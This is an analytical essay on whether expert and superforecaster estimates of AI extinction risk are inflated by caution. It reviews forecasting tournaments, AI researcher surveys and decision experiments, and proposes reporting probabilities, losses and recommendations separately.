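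Honest disagreement can produce the same gap just as easily. Suppose extinction requires people to build very powerful AI, then lose control of it, and then die as a result. If the experts give these steps probabilities of 60%, 25% and 20%, their total is 3%. If the superforecasters think each step is half as likely, their total is 0.38%. (These probabilities are invented, but a factor of two is a modest disagreement about any of the three.)

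The spread within each group makes the caution explanation less plausible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The odds for those two figures differ by a factor of 54. If all the experts shared one credence, their loss ratios would have to differ by that much. In a smaller follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 22 participants, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the skeptical group gave 0.12%, a difference in odds of about 200 times. The participants also looked for questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds most, which would have made little sense if they already agreed about the risk.

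Other evidence fits both explanations. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. Such people might give higher figures because they believe the risk is higher, or because they care more about not underestimating it.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. Caution could explain this difference, since only the long-range questions concerned extinction. But the same participants also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. Someone who raises their own number to be safe has no reason to misjudge everyone else's, so this suggests that they really did think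 the risk was high. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody would soon be able to prove them wrong, in which case the high figures would be biased but sincere.

So far, the case for hidden caution depends more on motive than on direct evidence. Campaigners may want to alarm people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to AI safety. Either motive might affect some people's numbers. But none of the forecasters discussed here says they raised a probability because of the stakes, and Hinton, the one who openly adjusts his number, lowers it.

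Participants in the tournament also decided how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different risks to humanity. The experts and the superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although their median probabilities of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. The experts didn't need to exaggerate that probability for the superforecasters to put AI first.

### Errors in both directions

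By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were scores on standard tests.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
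| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But anything that sped up AI in general would have made all four more likely, so the strength of the evidence is probably closer to that of a single outcome, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

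Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were nearly equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions wasn't significantly correlated with their views of long-term risks, so the results don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate.

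The forecasts of mathematics test scores are only weak evidence about caution. Someone who wanted to be on the safe side about AI would forecast faster progress than they expected. Both groups forecast too little progress, so if they did raise their forecasts out of caution, their private expectations must have been even further below the actual results. But a wrong forecast of a test score does no harm, so a person could answer honestly about the tests and still inflate the chance of extinction.

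Later forecasts erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts for 2025 tended to be too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. Their later forecasts were too low. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, but less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance.

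These comparisons use different measures, so they aren't a single track record. Still, if forecasters had consistently tried to avoid underestimating AI, they should have mostly overestimated it. The errors here look more like those of forecasters who were surprised first by slow progress and then by fast progress.

### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that a sincere forecast can still be a guess, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a guess. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers. Asteroid researchers can combine physics with records of thousands of small impacts. Extinction from AI has neither a set of similar events nor a reliable theory, which leaves only the forecaster's judgment. When they read tournament participants' reasons, they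 found speculation anyone might offer, such as that AI might seek resources in space instead of on Earth.

A result from the tournament's survey of the public supports them. People's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the survey asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, than when it asked for percentages. An FRI employee thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even so, it is hard to interpret a number as anyone's credence when it depends so heavily on the wording of the question.

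Narayanan and Kapoor also give a scoring argument for why risk estimates may be too high. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They conclude that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end. This goes too far, because the top of the range can have a higher expected penalty than the mean or even a lower estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 1% or 10%. The expected penalty is 0.186 for reporting 10%, 0.179 for reporting 1% and 0.157 for reporting the mean, 3.7%.

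In a footnote they acknowledge that the score rewards the mean, but they suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively think of as a true belief. They are right that a wide range can lead to a high number, since the mean here is 3.7%, well above the median of 1%. But that 3.7% is the forecaster's credence and includes no caution.

They next argue that no track record could show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and a trillion with squared error. These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects each score separately. If both predict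 the same events, their scores differ only when the true chance is below 1%. Roughly 100,000 forecasts are then enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of them need to be about such rare events. Collecting that many might be feasible for equipment failures or extreme weather, but not for extinction.

They mention reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them aside because people who call for restrictions have the burden of proof. That may be a reasonable rule for a liberal government, but it affects the threshold for acting, not the probability.

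The essay drew several replies. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host of Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding basic Bayesian probability, which lets people assign probabilities to unique events. That isn't quite fair, because they accept such probabilities in principle and object that these ones have too little support. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus gave a more practical defence in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that numerical forecasts show who is consistently right about AI progress and that policy makers can use them alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting AI milestones and economic effects. But they doubt that skill at those forecasts would carry over to extinction, and the tournament's results so far give them no reason to change their minds.

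Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they are confident that restricting AI development would be a mistake. In what may be the best objection to the essay, a reader asked in a comment why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. If nobody can tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

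A government that ignores the estimates is still making a choice, because doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is low enough. But it may not need a precise figure. A policy worth adopting at any probability above 0.1% is justified at both medians, 0.38% and 3%, and one that requires at least 10% is justified at neither. The choice between the medians matters only for policies with thresholds between them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that individual experts' estimates often fall outside that range, and that the most drastic policies are the ones whose value depends on who is right.

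Vague numbers also cause trouble when people react to them without a threshold in mind. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

Even a well-founded probability might be the wrong one for a decision, because it depends on which precautions the forecaster assumes. Another reader of the essay noted that the chance of an asteroid killing everyone is lower if people would deflect it, but that this is a bad reason to cancel the deflection programme. AI forecasts can be ambiguous in the same way, and the ambiguity is harder to resolve because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. If a forecaster estimates a 3% risk assuming safety work that halves it, cancelling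 that work would raise the risk to 6%. A government needs both figures to decide whether to fund the work, but published estimates usually give only one.

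## How can probabilities and recommendations be asked for and reported separately?

Anyone who commissions a forecast can avoid many of these ambiguities by asking separately for the probability, the losses and the recommendation. This works only if people can keep the stakes out of the probability they give, and experiments on how well they do this have had mixed results.

### Do the stakes leak into people's estimates?

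*From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) reviews evidence that the consequences of an error often affect people's estimates. In one experiment, Birnbaum and Stegner gave people several estimates of a used car's value and told them they were acting for either the buyer or the seller. They then asked for the car's "true" value, which should be the same for both. The buyers' agents gave more weight to the low estimates, and the sellers' agents to the high ones.

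Weber illustrates their model with two estimates of a car's value, $2,300 from a mechanic and $1,800 from an uncle who likes fixing cars. Someone who gives the mechanic 70% of the weight gets an average of $2,150. A buyer might then subtract a quarter of the $500 difference and answer $2,025, while a seller might add it and answer $2,275. If the two estimates were only $100 apart, the gap between the buyer's and seller's answers would shrink from $250 to $50, much as the optimal shift under asymmetric loss shrinks when uncertainty falls.

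Describing probabilities in words leaves even more room for the stakes to influence an estimate. Weber and Hilton asked people what probability they understood by a "slight chance" of an illness. Most gave a higher number for stomach trouble than for skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who considered themselves equally likely to get either gave the higher number for skin cancer. Weber's explanation is that underestimating the chance of cancer could be fatal, while overestimating it leads to a few unnecessary check-ups. People may make such adjustments without noticing, so a sincere estimate can still include caution.

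Another explanation is that severe outcomes attract attention. Weber suggests testing this by changing the consequences of a mistake without changing what people see. Only the asymmetric-loss explanation predicts that their answers will change.

The stakes seem to distort people's probability estimates less when researchers ask directly for a number. Weber cites experiments by Bar-Hillel and Budescu in which direct estimates showed little sign of wishful thinking, and concludes that decision analysts have been too quick to dismiss direct questions. Analysts often infer people's probabilities from their choices, but someone with an accurate probability may still choose cautiously. The experiments are encouraging for surveys, although laboratory events have far lower stakes than a pandemic or human extinction.

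Lawrence and O'Connor (2005) varied the losses from forecast errors. Their subjects played production managers, saw a diagram of what each error would cost, and earned cash bonuses that depended on those costs. Some diagrams favoured forecasting too high and others too low, and some penalised errors less severely than others. The subjects responded appropriately to the severity of the penalties, which supports the view that biased business forecasts can be deliberate and rational.

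This experiment shows what happens when an organization asks for a "forecast" and rewards something else. The subjects had a financial reason to skew their answers, so it doesn't show that stakes distort honest probabilities. *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions* (1996) argues that business estimates of this kind are in fact decisions.

### Splitting one task into three

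In three laboratory experiments, Lee and Siemsen (2017, *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making*) compared orders that people placed directly with orders calculated from three separate answers: a point forecast of demand, an estimate of the uncertainty, and a service level, which is the desired chance of having enough stock. For example, the newsagent's order of 108.6 copies combines a forecast of 100, a standard deviation of 20 and a service level of two-thirds.

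Splitting the task could improve performance, but not always. When the best service level was below 50%, people tended to set it too high. For example, the newsagent's best service level at the higher wholesale price was one-third, but a newsagent who dislikes running out of papers on most days might choose 60% and order 105 copies instead of 91.4, even with a perfect forecast. Splitting also did less well when demand was very uncertain, because the random errors in people's judgments were too large. It became the better method more generally when Lee and Siemsen also suggested order quantities. This is a good reason to calculate the action a person's answers imply and show it to them, instead of leaving them to combine the answers in their heads.

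Many organizations assign the forecast and the decision based on it to different people. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2024) reports an experiment in which one person prepared the forecast and another set the service level. Dividing the work helped when the task was harder, such as when demand was very uncertain, because people adjusted their own part to offset their partner's errors.

Suppose the forecaster says 110 copies when the evidence supports 100. A partner who suspects this could lower the service level from 67% to 47%, and the order would still be 108.6. But neither number could be used on its own, because the forecast would be too high and the service level would no longer show how much the newsagent minds running out. An organization that plans to publish both numbers should have the partner challenge the forecast openly instead.

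### What AI researchers have told surveys

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI venues, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. The 2024 results were not yet out in late 2025.

The survey asks for credences and for some recommendations. Respondents divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also receives one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", chosen at random. The 2023 results were:

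| Cause in the question | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. The medians exaggerate this inconsistency. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises from just under half to just over half. Here the shares were 47% and 51%, and because different people answered each question, that difference could be chance.

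Wording had a much larger effect on dates. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of human-level AI by certain years, the answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. When they asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the answer was 17 years. Asking about automating every occupation instead of every task moved the combined date from 2047 to 2116.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective. Grace replies to several criticisms of the survey in *FAQ*, noting that the invitation doesn't mention risk and that people who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else.

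This is good evidence that the median isn't the result of worried researchers signing up in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the question, because everyone saw similar wording. In the persuasion tournament's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages produced far lower estimates. Grace doubts that AI researchers write 5% when they mean a tiny number, since someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. That seems right, but it would be easy to check by asking a random half of respondents for odds.

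### Credences and recommendations can move apart

The survey also asks how much society should prioritize AI safety research, compared with now. The next table compares the answers with the probabilities of an extremely bad outcome.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

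Support for safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, too much to be chance, while the median probability stayed the same. From 2022 to 2023 the mean probability fell by more than a third, but support didn't. If respondents had been raising their probabilities to justify their recommendations, probabilities and support should have risen together.

Researchers may have changed their minds about something else. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. Respondents also came to think that specifying what people want from AI was a more important and harder problem. Earlier dates for human-level AI can't explain much of the change, because the expected date moved by only one year. The question is also relative to current efforts, so people who gave the same answer in different years may have wanted different amounts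 of research.

Other answers show why a probability alone doesn't determine a recommendation. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. But 35% said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. A majority also rated the problem of specifying human wishes as very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other AI problems.

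These comparisons are between group totals. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers, so someone could check whether the people who gave high probabilities also wanted more safety research.

Questions about concern are harder to use. About 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. Respondents might consider the virus scenario less likely but far more harmful, or they might consider both scenarios very likely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate how likely a scenario is from how disastrous it would be. They also don't report any question about how much people would give up to reduce a risk, so the survey covers how likely respondents think outcomes are and what they think should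 be done, but not the losses that connect the two.

### A panel that asks only for forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly. In the ninth wave, from May to June 2026, it asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about major risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years:

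| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This separates beliefs about how fast AI will advance from beliefs about how dangerous it will be at a given speed. A single probability combines the two. Suppose two experts accept the figures for 2100 and treat slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, but disagree about how likely each is. One who gives rapid progress a 30% chance should put the total risk at 4.4%, and one who gives it an 80% chance should put it at 8.4%.

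The figures don't show how much deliberately slowing AI down would help. Worlds with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as how well governments cooperate, and a slowdown might not change those.

LEAP also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. These forecasts don't measure support for restrictions, since someone who thought restrictions foolish could give the same answers. The institute reports only forecasts from this wave, so the results can't show how the panel's probabilities relate to its recommendations.

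The institute's smaller study explored why concerned participants put the probability at 20% and sceptical participants put it at 0.12%. To find out whether the two groups also disagree about acceptable risks, an interviewer could ask each group what it would recommend if the other group's probability were right. If the concerned group would drop a proposal at 0.12% and the sceptical group would adopt it at 20%, the difference in probabilities explains their disagreement about the proposal. If the concerned group would keep the proposal even at 0.12%, its threshold for supporting it is below that figure.

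### Four questions, in order

Suppose a government agency asks experts whether a company should have to add a safeguard to an AI model before releasing it. An interviewer could ask for the following.

1. **The event.** The interviewer defines it as a cyberattack that uses the model within two years of release and causes at least $500 million of damage, assuming that the company doesn't add the safeguard. The definition also needs to state who will decide whether the event has happened.
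2. **The probability.** The expert gives a number, then a range, before the interviewer asks about losses. For a date or an amount of damage, the expert gives several percentiles.
3. **The losses and costs.** The expert estimates the cost of the safeguard, the average damage from such an attack, and how much of it the safeguard would prevent. The interviewer also asks for the lowest probability at which the expert would recommend the safeguard.
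4. **The recommendation.** The expert gives one, and the interviewer compares it with the earlier answers.

Small differences in definition matter a great deal. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. They gave a 1% to 5% chance, depending on the speed of AI progress, of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by then. A newspaper could call either event an "AI disaster". Similarly, when the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, shortly after the wave closed, this didn't count as a restriction on release because the company had already released them.

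Experts who know what a cyberattack can do will know the stakes even if the agency asks for the probability before the losses. The agency can test whether the order of the questions affects the probabilities by asking a random half of the experts about losses first. If the safeguard costs a hundredth of the loss it prevents, an expert who fully adjusted the probability for the stakes would report 84% instead of 5%, by the odds formula with a ratio of 99. A large survey could detect a much smaller shift. Similar answers from the two halves would show that the order made little difference, but the stakes might still have influenced both.

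If the safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent an average loss of $1 billion, the cost-loss threshold for the comparison in the last step is 1%.

| Expert | Probability | Recommendation | Do the answers fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | Require the safeguard | Yes |
| Ben | 0.2% | Require the safeguard | No |
| Chloe | 5% | Don't require it | No |

Ben may care about something the dollar figures leave out, such as public trust in AI, and the question about the lowest acceptable probability gives him a chance to include it. Chloe may doubt that the safeguard would work, or believe the government has no right to impose it. Neither is necessarily mistaken, so the interviewer should ask why before suggesting a correction. The interviewer should also keep the original answers and mark any revisions. Otherwise Ben could raise his probability to 2% to justify his recommendation, the kind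 of adjustment the questionnaire is meant to expose.

A survey with many respondents should compare each person's probability with that person's own threshold for acting, because comparing medians can mislead. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 5%, 4% and 0.5%, and would support a safeguard if their probability were above 10%, 1% and 1% respectively. The median probability of 4% is above the median threshold of 1%, yet two of the three experts oppose the safeguard.

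### A report that keeps the answers apart

Ana's advice could appear in this form:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Cyberattack using the model within two years, causing at least $500 million of damage, if there is no safeguard |
| Credence | 5% |
| Range | 2 to 8%, the probabilities she thinks the evidence could support |
| Assumed cost-loss ratio | 0.01 ($10 million to prevent an average loss of $1 billion) |
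| Recommended action | Require the safeguard |
| The advice would change if | The credence fell below 1% |

Without the safeguard, the expected loss is $50 million, five times the cost of preventing it. Even at the bottom of Ana's range, it is $20 million. The whole range is above 1%, so narrowing it wouldn't change this decision. The agency would do better to spend its time checking the other entries.

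The most important of these may be how well the safeguard works. If it prevents only half the damage, the ratio rises to 0.02, and the advice depends on whether the true figure is at the very bottom of Ana's range. If it prevents only a tenth, the ratio is 0.10 and the advice reverses, although her credence is still 5%. If it prevents all the damage but costs $60 million, the ratio is 0.06, which is within her range, so further research on the probability could be worth paying for.

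Readers who disagree with Ana can change one entry and keep the rest. An official who thinks an attack would cause only $100 million in avoidable damage can use a ratio of 0.10 and reject the safeguard without disputing the 5%.

### Objections

All this takes respondents' time. Grace and colleagues paid people $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, and they kept it short by giving most questions to random subsets of respondents. Random subsets don't work well here because the interviewer has to compare one person's answers to all four questions, so it would be better to ask each person about fewer events. When time is very short, the interviewer can ask for the lowest probability at which the person would act instead of asking detailed questions about losses. Even that may not be worth the trouble for a routine decision with little at stake.

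A more serious worry is false precision. A table with 5% and 0.01 in it can look more scientific than the judgments behind it, and Grace lists the inconsistency of experts' answers across different wordings among the survey's main weaknesses. Ana can help by rounding her numbers and publishing the range. Using words instead would make things worse. If she wrote "a slight chance", readers who feared cyberattacks might understand a higher probability than readers who didn't, so the stakes would affect the reported probability after all. Weber cites a survey in which most people wanted to receive probabilities as numbers but preferred to give them as words, which are harder to prove wrong.

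For a catastrophe, the cost-loss ratio may be much less certain than the probability. Ana could then give a recommendation for each of several ratios. With a credence of 5%, she would recommend the safeguard at 0.001 and 0.01 but not at 0.1, so an agency that can't decide between 0.001 and 0.01 would get the same advice either way.

Asking separate questions also can't prevent dishonest answers. An expert who wants the safeguard can exaggerate the probability, the damage or both. But each is then a separate claim, so security researchers can dispute the 5% probability and accountants can dispute the $10 million damage estimate.

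Some readers will quote only one number from a report, and this one has several percentages. A journalist might mistake the 1% threshold for the risk, or report the 8% because it is more alarming. Ana can make this less likely by putting the two main figures in one sentence: "I put the chance of a major attack at 5%, and I would recommend the safeguard at any chance above 1%." If the journalist quotes only the 5%, readers still learn her estimate of the risk.

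People can also shorten the name of the event when they quote a forecast. Grace warns that summarizing the AI survey's results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because the questions also cover permanent and severe disempowerment, and nobody knows how much of the 5% is for each. Report writers should therefore choose a short name for the event that is accurate even without the definition.
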